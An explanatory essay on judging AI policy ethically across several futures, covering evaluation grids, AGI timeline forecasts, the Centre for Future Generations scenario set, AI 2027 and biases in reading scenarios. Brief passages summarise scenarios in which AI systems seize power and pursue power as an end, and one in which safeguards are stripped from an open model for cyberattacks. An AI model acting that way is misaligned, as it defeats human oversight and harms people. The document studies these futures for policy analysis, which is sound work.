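# Judging the ethics of future AI across several scenarios, and who benefits under each

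## What it means to judge AI across several futures

Judging artificial intelligence (AI) across several futures means working out how a choice someone faces now, such as a law, a tax or a research programme, would turn out for different people under each of several ways AI might develop. It is more common to pick the most likely future first and judge the choice there. Some ethicists, economists and policy researchers prefer to consider several futures because specialists disagree by decades about when the most capable systems will arrive, and because a choice that is fair in one future can be unfair in another. The method comes from military and corporate planning, and ethicists took it up in earnest only in the 2000s.

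### Forecast, scenario, path, end state

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability attached, such as "there is a 60% chance that software will do most of the bookkeeping in France by 2032". A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, which its author doesn't claim is the most likely. For example, a scenario might be that AI systems stop making costly errors in 2028, their price falls, tax offices start to accept returns that no human has checked, and small firms dismiss their bookkeepers within two years. Being improbable would not refute this scenario, but it would fail if its parts contradicted each other, for instance if firms dismissed every bookkeeper while the law still required a bookkeeper's signature.

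The development path is the sequence of technical, economic and political steps by which AI reaches a given level of capability and use. The end state is the situation at the end of that path, described without its history. For example, in one end state software keeps nearly all the books and hardly anyone works as a bookkeeper. Many paths lead to this end state. On one, a single supplier takes over the market in two years and most bookkeepers lose their jobs in mid-career. On another, dozens of suppliers compete for twenty-five years and the trade shrinks mainly because nobody replaces the bookkeepers who retire.

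History can also determine which end state a society gets stuck with. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) use "lock-in" for cases where a technology becomes so widely used that changing course is extremely difficult. Their mild example is the QWERTY keyboard, a typewriter layout that dates from an 1878 patent.

### The evaluation grid

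An evaluation grid is a table with options down the side and scenarios across the top. Each cell records what happens to each affected group under that option in that scenario. For example, a government that wants to help bookkeepers could pay for three-year retraining courses now, or set up an insurance fund that replaces part of a worker's wage after a dismissal.

| | Fast path: software takes over the books within two years | Slow path: the same change takes twenty-five years |
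|---|---|---|
| **Retrain now** | Bookkeepers: most lose their jobs before they finish the course. Taxpayers: pay for training that comes late. Small firms: get cheap accounts soon. | Bookkeepers: change trade before their pay falls far. Taxpayers: pay a moderate bill. Small firms: get cheap accounts much later. |
| **Insure against dismissal** | Bookkeepers: keep part of their income while they look for work. Taxpayers: pay a large bill at once. Small firms: get cheap accounts soon. | Bookkeepers: see their pay sink year by year and receive nothing, since nobody dismisses them. Taxpayers: pay very little. Small firms: get cheap accounts much later. |

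For the bookkeepers, insurance is the better option on the fast path and retraining on the slow one. The government's choice matters little to the small firms, because the timing of their gain depends on the path. A single verdict on "the effect of AI on bookkeeping" would leave out both facts.

The grid still depends on prediction, which is a fair complaint against it, because every cell rests on a conditional claim. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates plain forecasting questions (will the Democrats win the next election?) from conditional ones (if they win, how does that change the chance of a stock market crash?), and warns that even a good conditional answer may not show what causes what, which is what a decision-maker wants to know. For example, bookkeepers who sign up for retraining might earn more afterwards simply because the ambitious ones sign up, but the cell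 should record the effect of the course itself. Skill at plain questions also doesn't automatically carry over to conditional ones. In a test about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on the conditional kind. The grid therefore replaces one big prediction with many smaller ones, some of them hard, but its user doesn't have to decide at the outset which column will come true.

### Why one date is a weak basis

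In September 2026, OpenAI reported strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend. Fortune (2026) adds that the system could set its own research questions, unlike the "research intern" OpenAI believes it already has, which carries out well-defined tasks under direction.

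A much later date comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting world events), who answered a survey in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. On the condition that this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The condition is easy to overlook. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and roughly 20% by 2039. (Only roughly, because the medians of separate answers need not describe any one person's view.)

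OpenAI's date is a target that the company is spending money to hit, while the panel's is a forecast of a far broader ability. To pass the panel's test, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system could meet OpenAI's target in 2028 and still fail that test for years, so the twenty-two-year gap between the dates overstates the disagreement.

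Newer forecasts restore most of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026 for the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios. They said a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone is close to the panel's AGI, which the experts gave about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, and differences in definition cannot explain a gap that large.

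The main evidence behind the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months before, the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. This was their second big revision of the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the automation of software engineering at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

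Others read the evidence differently. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, and that OpenAI, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also shortened his forecast. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he put human-level AI five to ten years away in December 2025 and two to three years away in October 2026, though the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai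 mare risc al AI* (2026) summarises, 22.3% (23 people) answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% (4 people) that nobody can build it. The sample is small, but the respondents all answered the same question and saw the same definition.

Recent progress favours the shorter dates, up to a point. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The panel's own answers fit this pattern. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours, 80% of the time. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey closed.

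Still, eighteen months of near-term results cannot show whether progress will stall in the 2030s. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none seemed especially reliable. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) attributes experts' poor record of prediction to bias, partial perspectives, trends that change or end, and unnoticed feedback. He also doubts that surveying more experts would solve this, since all their estimates could be flawed in the same way.

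A government that expects decisive AI systems in 2050 can negotiate a treaty on AI over ten years, let schools and pension rules adapt a generation at a time, and leave the market power of AI companies for later governments to undo. If AI takes over AI research in 2028 instead, the treaty will still be a draft and the companies that own the systems will set the terms. A government that expects decisive systems in 2028 might put all advanced AI work under one licensed developer, suspend competition law, and take money from schools to pay for security. If those systems then take until 2050, it will have created a monopoly twenty years before it had any use for one and underfunded the schooling of a generation of pupils. The blogger Zvi criticises both kinds of planning in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it counts on the crucial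 events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

For choices that are easy to revise, a defender of forecasting can rightly reply that people should act on the best current date and revise as they learn. This works less well for treaties and monopolies, because they last much longer than some forecasts. The AI Futures group, for example, changed its dates within three months.

There is also a circularity that better forecasting would not remove. The 2027 date holds only if nobody slows development, and whether to slow it is among the choices people want to judge. Harford argues in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, a newspaper column in Arabic translation, that people often use forecasts to shape the future as well as to describe it. A company's published target, for example, can do both.

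### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would give them. By contrast, an insurer does not know which houses will burn next year, but it has long records of fires, and its rivals would calculate much the same odds from them. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 study by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes for the research institute RAND, set out the idea of deep uncertainty and also included disagreement over how to value the outcomes.

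The dispute over AI timelines is partly about which trend to extend, so more data would narrow it but might not settle it. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from how quickly AI is taking over and speeding up research work. The critics in Mother Jones argue that recent gains relied on money and computing power that may not keep growing, and that evidence of AI's effects is weaker outside simulated tests.

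Individuals may always be able to assign a probability to a scenario, and may even be rationally required to, as some philosophers hold. But a parliament, or two companies bargaining over a pause in AI development, has to act while the people involved assign very different probabilities.

### Where the method comes from

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, had to advise the United States military on nuclear war, which had no precedents to draw statistics from. He wrote step-by-step accounts of how such a war might begin and proceed, and called them "scenarios", a word he took from the film business. Pierre Wack brought the technique into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s his team described futures in which oil-exporting countries held back supply and prices rose sharply, so Shell's managers had already thought about such a shock when it came in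 1973. Wack cared less about being right than about changing how managers saw their world. Harford likewise thinks scenario planning is valuable partly because the process brings experts and decision-makers together to think about the unexpected.

Kahn and Wack both advised clients on what to do, while technology assessment considered the effects on everyone else. The US Congress founded an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the wider effects of new technologies before it legislated, and closed it in 1995. Several European parliaments set up similar offices. In the 2000s, philosophers who worked on nanotechnology and genetics began to consider the moral questions that future technologies might raise. James Moor argued in *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2005) that ethics has to begin before a technology is established and continue as its effects become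 clear. Methods of anticipatory ethics grew out of that work, and groups such as the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, now write sets of scenarios for AI itself.

### Some economics for reading the cells

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of companies, land, buildings and machines. If a country earns 100 in a year and 60 of it is pay, the labour share is 60%. Suppose AI raises national income to 150 and total pay to 75. The labour share falls to 50%, yet workers as a group earn a quarter more. The labour share can therefore fall without workers becoming poorer, if owners' income grows faster than theirs.

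Automation means that AI does a task in place of a worker, and augmentation means that AI makes the worker more productive at it. Software that files tax returns by itself is an example of automation, while software that lets a bookkeeper serve forty clients instead of twenty is an example of augmentation. Augmentation can also reduce the need for workers. If the number of clients stays the same, the second program halves the number of bookkeepers needed.

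Real workplaces mix the two. OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday in its research organisation in August 2026, which looks like automation. But people set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, can lag many years behind what the technology is able to do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity, often raise productivity markedly only after many complementary inventions. The panel's definition of AGI allows for such a lag, because a system that costs five times as much as a human worker would count as AGI, but few employers would buy it to replace her. Even a correct date for AGI would leave most of the grid blank.

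Filling in the grid requires finding out who benefits on each path, which depends on wages, prices and who owns the systems. People then have to choose an option without knowing which path will occur, so they need a rule for choosing. One such rule is to choose an option that is never disastrous over one that usually does better.

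## How sets of AI scenarios are built and how they can mislead

The choice of scenarios for the columns of an evaluation grid can decide the result in advance. If a government considers only futures in which software replaces bookkeepers within two years, it will never find a case for retraining them. Planners have therefore developed procedures for building sets of scenarios that cover more than their creators' own worries. These procedures still rely heavily on judgement, and they do not stop readers from overestimating the probability of a well-told story.

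### From a list of factors to a few stories

The most systematic procedure is morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. A planner lists the uncertain factors that matter to the decision and gives each one a few possible values. For AI, the factors might be the speed of technical progress, the number of leading developers, the reliability of the systems, public access to the strongest models, tension between the United States and China, and the strictness of regulation. If each of the six can be low, medium or high, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, each of which is the outline of a scenario.

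Writing 729 stories is impractical, so the planner next removes combinations whose values conflict. Checking pairs of values is quicker than checking whole combinations, because six factors make 15 pairs, each with 9 pairs of values, for a total of 135 checks. One conflicting pair can eliminate many combinations. If the planner decides that very strict regulation rules out fast progress, she removes 81 of the 729, because the other four factors can take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sets of values.

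Deciding which pairs of assumptions to rule out involves a lot of forecasting, though it looks like logic. For example, strict regulation and fast progress can coexist, since a laboratory might break the law in secret or a government might exempt its own projects. A planner who rules out that pair is predicting that regulation would work. She may be right, but readers who see only the remaining scenarios will not know that she made a prediction.

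She picks a few of the remaining candidates that differ in ways that matter for the decision, and writes each one out as a sequence of events with dates, actors and causes. Economists often leave out the story and define a scenario by the settings of a model. Many planners skip the long list, choose the two factors they consider most important, and write one scenario for each cell of a two-by-two grid. This is faster but may miss futures that depend on a third factor.

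### The Centre for Future Generations set

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published *The future of AI*, one of the most fully documented sets of AI scenarios. It has five scenarios with two endings each, sorted by two variables. The first is whether AI that does AI research brings rapid growth in ability (fast) or progress levels off (gradual). The second is whether a single dominant actor develops advanced AI (centralised) or several compete to develop it (decentralised).

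The two variables are mainly a guide for readers, because CFG used many more to build the set. CFG reports that it began with 25 factors that could change high-stakes decisions, though its published lists name only 22. It then dropped those it considered mainly causes or mainly effects of the others, and turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions. They include whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, whereas all 25 factors would have given more than 33 million.

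CFG lists four kinds of combination that it struck out:

- The US and Chinese governments race for AI supremacy, but AI cannot automate AI research. CFG thought that AI would not become a top security priority without such rapid gains.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of everyone, the US lead over China is under a year, and there is no international agreement.
- Developers have released powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and nobody misuses them on a large scale.
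- AI cannot automate AI research, and nobody knows how to keep very capable systems aligned. CFG reasoned that alignment matters less if AI stays weaker.

These rules reduce the 512 combinations to 210. Together, the rules about the race and alignment involve three factors and allow 5 of their 8 combinations. The rule about leads allows 7 of the 8 combinations of three other factors, and the rule about open models allows 3 of the 4 combinations of two more. No rule restricts the ninth factor, which doubles the total, so the number left is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

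CFG then used judgement to reduce the remaining combinations to ten storylines. Its team grouped similar combinations, discussed which groups it must include, and merged those that would lead to much the same story. It wanted no more than about ten storylines, to avoid overwhelming readers. This approach is sensible, but it leaves enormous freedom. There are more than three billion ways to pick five combinations out of 210, so a different team could follow the same published rules and arrive at a very different set.

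Some of the rules also exclude possible futures. If a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, the leading American company is behind, so its lead over China is, read literally, under a year. The rule about leads therefore excludes this future, even though nothing in it is contradictory. The rule about open models has a different purpose. CFG says it left out harmless open models, though they are plausible, because misuse is more relevant to policy. That reason is good enough for emergency planning, but a legislator deciding whether to ban powerful open models also needs a scenario in which the ban prevents no disaster and only deprives hospitals and small firms of a cheap tool.

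For the same reason, the number of scenarios that end badly doesn't show how likely disaster is. CFG considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it.

| Scenario | Two endings | Initial yearly growth of the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem | 2.5 times |
| Big AI | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | 3 times |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause | 3.25 times |
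| Arms race | Hot war; Multipolar world | 3.25 times |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | 3.5 times |

The last column gives the assumed yearly growth in the computation used for the largest training run, before CFG reduces it to account for shortages of power, chips and data. These rates make the scenarios easier to compare, but because CFG chose them to match the stories, they add no evidence that any of the stories will happen.

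In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI starts a training run in 2027 with five times the computing power of any public model. In the ending called "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains and AI shares collapse. Cheap models that run on ordinary phones and laptops still spread, and most people have time to adapt. In the ending called "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds and rivals hire away the researchers who know how it was done. Another company, OmniAI, publishes a comparable model, and in December 2027 a group strips out its safeguards. Hackers then use the model to attack shops, logistics networks and town governments. By mid-2028, small firms are paying AI companies for protection against attacks that those companies' own releases made possible.

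Small firms therefore gain in one ending and lose in the other, although the first two years are the same in both. The endings diverge after a technical result that nobody in the story controls. A policy for small firms would have to be in place before anyone knew that result.

Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government commented on drafts between September 2024 and April 2025. CFG excluded people who worked directly for the AI industry. The comments changed the set. For example, the team had assumed an arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff between several powers was also plausible, so "Arms race" now has both endings.

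The experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and CFG used that group's estimates as an upper bound on computing power. Any agreement between the CFG scenarios and the AI Futures Project's own work is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

The scenarios' dates have quickly become outdated. In the Plateau scenario, progress has flattened by late 2026 and companies can no longer raise the money for ever-larger models. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at about twice its historical pace in November 2026, which is evidence against that timing. A plateau is still possible, since progress could stall in 2029 or 2035, but anyone using the set now should move the stall to a later date.

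### Futures people want, and one best guess

Scenario writers have different aims. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of how computer scientists use scenarios, repeats a distinction from futures research between predictive scenarios (what will happen?), explorative ones (what can happen?) and normative ones (how can a specific target be reached?). The CFG set is explorative.

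The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, has published two pathways that come closer to the normative kind. In the "Tool AI" pathway, people build powerful systems that assist them but have little ability to act on their own, and get many of the benefits usually associated with AGI without building it. In the "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway, many groups develop technologies for protection and coordination without central direction. The institute says it does not prescribe a single preferred outcome. It chose these two because people often mention them but rarely work them out in detail.

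Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both pathways from expert interviews and comments on drafts, with 13 named contributors to each. Contributors to the d/acc pathway included Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who coined the term. Advocates of d/acc can explain how such a future could work, but they are badly placed to judge how likely it is. Foresight Institute partly addressed this by separately asking the public about milestones on each pathway on the forecasting site Metaculus, with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments.

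A future that people want also fits awkwardly into an evaluation grid, where the columns should hold what the decision-maker cannot control and the rows what she can. Tool AI depends both on how useful systems with little autonomy turn out to be, which a government cannot control, and on whether anyone restricts autonomous systems, which it can. If a government treats the whole pathway as one column, it may assume that the restriction will happen by itself and conclude that no law is needed.

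*AI 2027* is closest to the predictive kind. The AI Futures Project, which published it in April 2025, describes it as its best guess, informed by trends, war games, expert comments and experience at OpenAI. It is a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until they far surpass humans in late 2027. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company and the US government keep racing against China, and the AI systems eventually seize power. In the other, the company and the government slow down, and a small group of people keeps control.

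The story's "best guess" is easy to mistake for a median forecast. In the story, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, but Lifland's median date for that milestone was 2030, as he recalls in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The two dates can be consistent because the most likely single year often comes well before the median, the year by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose the chance of the milestone is 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller in each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in the 2030s. A story has to put the event in one year, so it cannot show that spread.

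### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the main danger of detailed scenarios. People often judge two things to be more probable together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known test, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

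Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. Estimates averaged 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion and break together. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine, even though the second description covers fewer possible futures than the first.

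A scenario comes true only if many things all happen. "Decentralised mayhem" needs at least five: FrontierAI's run succeeds, rivals learn its secrets, OmniAI publishes a comparable model, someone strips out the safeguards without weakening the model, and most organisations ignore the warnings. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it would be 11%. A reader who finds each step plausible may still feel that the whole story is about 80% likely.

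Critics of scenarios sometimes conclude too much from this arithmetic. Each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps, and one event often makes the next nearly certain. If staff always move between AI companies after a breakthrough, the second step barely lowers the story's probability. More importantly, the ending of an improbable story can still be likely, because other stories may end the same way. Suppose AI could cause a wave of cyberattacks by 2029 in ten separate ways, only one of which can happen, and each has a 5% chance. Any story about one of them is then very probably false, but the chance of the wave is 50%.

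Lifland makes a similar point about *AI 2027* in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the story, the AI systems come to value power, resources and other things useful for almost any purpose as ends in themselves. He recalls that the team gave this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He says an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict that any specific claim about them is unlikely to be true. Refuting the story's account of the AI's goals therefore doesn't show that AI will stay under control, and a reader who finds the account convincing still has little reason to expect it to happen.

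Readers can partly protect themselves by counting cases instead of estimating percentages. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, 65% of students made the mistake when they estimated percentages of men in a health survey, compared with 25% when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. A minister could likewise ask how many of 100 possible futures contain a wave of cyberattacks, and how many of those begin with a stolen training secret. Asking this way makes it obvious that the second number cannot be larger than the first.

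### Experiments with scenario exercises

Comparing several scenarios, as readers usually do, can also inflate their estimates of how likely those scenarios are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists and well-informed outsiders how likely various futures were for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. They then worked through scenarios leading to different outcomes and judged the probabilities again. Participants raised the probability of each future they had imagined in detail but did not lower the rest by as much, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

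Someone might give a 25% chance to each of CFG's Plateau, Big AI, Arms race and Take-off scenarios, and no chance to anything else. She then reads a persuasive account of each scenario and raises her estimate for it to 40%, which brings her total to 160%. Each estimate looks reasonable by itself, so she may never notice the problem unless she adds them up.

Tversky and Derek Koehler had measured the same tendency in 1994 with a simpler question. Students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Others estimated the parts separately, at 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Listing the parts brought to mind causes that the general description had left vague.

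Tetlock also found that the exercise affected "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas, more than "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea, even though foxes were the better forecasters in his main study. Their readiness to consider new possibilities normally helped them, but here it led them to judge too many scenarios too likely.

The results count against using scenario exercises to estimate probabilities. But most planners want a decision that will hold up if they turn out to be wrong, and controlled studies are more encouraging about that use. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is useful because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a choice was worded.

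In the study closest to real policy, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked transport professionals to judge long-range investments before and after considering them in several scenarios. The exercise did not make the professionals more or less confident overall. Their opinion of an investment rose or fell according to how it did in the scenario they had just considered, and after several scenarios they more often preferred investments that they could adapt later.

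This evidence is modest because the studies recorded only what people thought and chose within an exercise, and didn't follow the flexible investments for twenty years to see whether they paid off. Preferring flexibility can also be a mistake if it costs too much. Still, the studies conflict with Tetlock's result less than they first appear to, because someone can become worse at predicting which future will happen and better at noticing that her favourite plan fails in one of them. A government can allow for both effects by collecting its probabilities separately, requiring them to add up to 100%, and using the scenarios to look for weaknesses in its options.

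### How AI 2027 has fared so far

A vague scenario can avoid being wrong, but *AI 2027* makes many numerical predictions for specific dates, which its authors have since checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive claims to be on schedule.

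The predictions behind this average varied widely in accuracy. The story predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well AI fixes bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The story gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while the real gap between the top American companies appeared to be two months at most.

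The grade also depends on how it is calculated. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, so that computing did not dominate, they got between 58% and 66%. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the category average because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The length of programming task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 66% of the pace on the graph published with the story. That graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace on a corrected version.

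Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the grade to adjust the story's dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. This method assumes that events are unfolding as they do in the story, only at a different speed. If they unfold differently, for instance because research still needs humans at some stage, adjusting the dates does not correct the error.

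In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. Part of the rise may come from a change in what they counted. They removed the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the clear miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also acknowledged errors. In the story, China combines its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but this had not happened. The largest error was about how much the public cares about AI, which had not changed in the survey they had chosen.

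In August, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research was still well behind the story. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. Progress may really have accelerated, but the reversal depends largely on one report about one company. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times its historical rate. According to Mother Jones, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and their estimate relies on scores from well-specified tests.

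Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the story with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI in their own everyday work, and finds slower progress. The length of real tasks AI could complete reliably at OpenAI, he finds, grew much more slowly between June and October than the story implies, and the gap was widening. Real research is messier than a test with a clear right answer. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, so his findings and METR's may both be correct about the companies they describe. For now, *AI 2027* seems to have been a good guide to the direction of events in 2025 and 2026 but too fast on most measures. Its record so far gives almost no evidence about which of the two endings is more likely, because the point where they branch is still in the future.

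The story's success creates a risk that people will treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Zvi, who thinks that timeline is a real possibility, worries that some already do. A planner who does so is again judging every choice against a single future.

### Who writes the scenarios, and who checks them

To study who takes part in this work, Barnett and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer science, for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. Of 555 records, 59 papers qualified, and 21 of these were mainly about AI. The number of qualifying papers rose from about two a year between 2015 and 2020 to 15 in 2024.

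People without professional expertise in the technology wrote the scenarios alone in 20% of the papers and together with experts in another 27%. In a further 17%, experts wrote the scenarios and non-experts evaluated them. In the remaining papers, about a third of the total, non-experts neither wrote nor evaluated the scenarios. In three papers, the researchers did both.

People who take part in building scenarios may have little influence over them. The most common arrangement, in 21 papers, was consultation, in which participants rate or comment on what they are given. Experts wrote the scenarios in 19 of those papers. Participants had real authority over the process in only five papers, and in all five non-experts wrote the scenarios. In one of these, ovaHimba communities in Namibia and Angola walked through their settlements together and discussed what technology they would want there.

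Studies in this literature mostly evaluate a scenario by finding out how people react to it, such as whether it worries them, what they would change and what it makes them notice. This is useful for learning about people's needs and values, which was the most common purpose in the review (22 papers), but it does not test whether the scenario is probable or whether its causes and effects are right. Barnett and colleagues recorded how many people evaluated each set of scenarios and what expertise they had, but did not list accuracy among the features. Their search left out philosophy, law and futures research, so practice in those fields may differ.

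The people who build a set of scenarios influence which factors it includes. CFG consulted specialists in AI forecasting, security, biotechnology and China, and its nine factors reflect those subjects. It dropped job loss, which it defined as a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment because of AI, reasoning that this depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. But the earlier example of the bookkeepers shows that other factors also matter a great deal. Equally capable software could put most of them out of work in two years or leave them to retire over twenty-five, depending on competition between suppliers, the law on signatures and how fast firms adopt it. CFG also says it deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption and changes in particular industries. A defence ministry may not need these, but a bookkeepers' union would have to add pay and jobs to every scenario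 before using the set.

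## How moral questions are drawn out of a scenario

Suppose that by 2029 most tenants in a city let AI assistants negotiate their rent. Poorer tenants use a free assistant, while richer tenants pay for one that has better information about the market and bargains harder. The table gives average monthly rents for similar flats, including the cost of the assistant.

| | Before assistants | With assistants |
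|---|---|---|
| Poorer tenants | 1,070 | 1,050 |
| Richer tenants | 1,000 | 950 |
| Gap | 70 | 100 |

The scenario has dates, actors and prices, but no moral judgement. One reader may object that poorer tenants now pay 100 more than richer ones for the same kind of flat. Another may reply that poorer tenants pay 20 less than they used to, and that rich people have always been able to hire better lawyers. Ethicists have devised procedures for finding moral questions, so that the list doesn't depend on who reads the scenario.

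### Anticipatory technology ethics

*Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) presents a procedure for technologies that are still in the laboratory or just leaving it. The procedure uses a description of the technology, forecasts of what people will make and do with it, and a checklist of values to produce a list of moral issues and assess how much each one matters.

The ethicist describes the technology at three levels. The technology level is the family of techniques, such as splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. The artifact level covers what people build with them, such as reactors, bombs and smoke detectors. The application level covers particular uses by particular people. Some issues arise at the technology level. For example, anyone who generates nuclear power will produce radioactive waste. Others arise only in use, as when a drug harms patients who take it with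 another drug. Brey warns that the most general issues need not be the most important. Nuclear weapons, for instance, probably matter more than any objection to nuclear technology as such.

Engineers can explain the techniques, but ethicists need forecasts for the artifacts and applications. Brey advises ethicists to start with existing studies, then consult experts (including historians, sociologists and marketing specialists), and do their own forecasting only if they still know too little.

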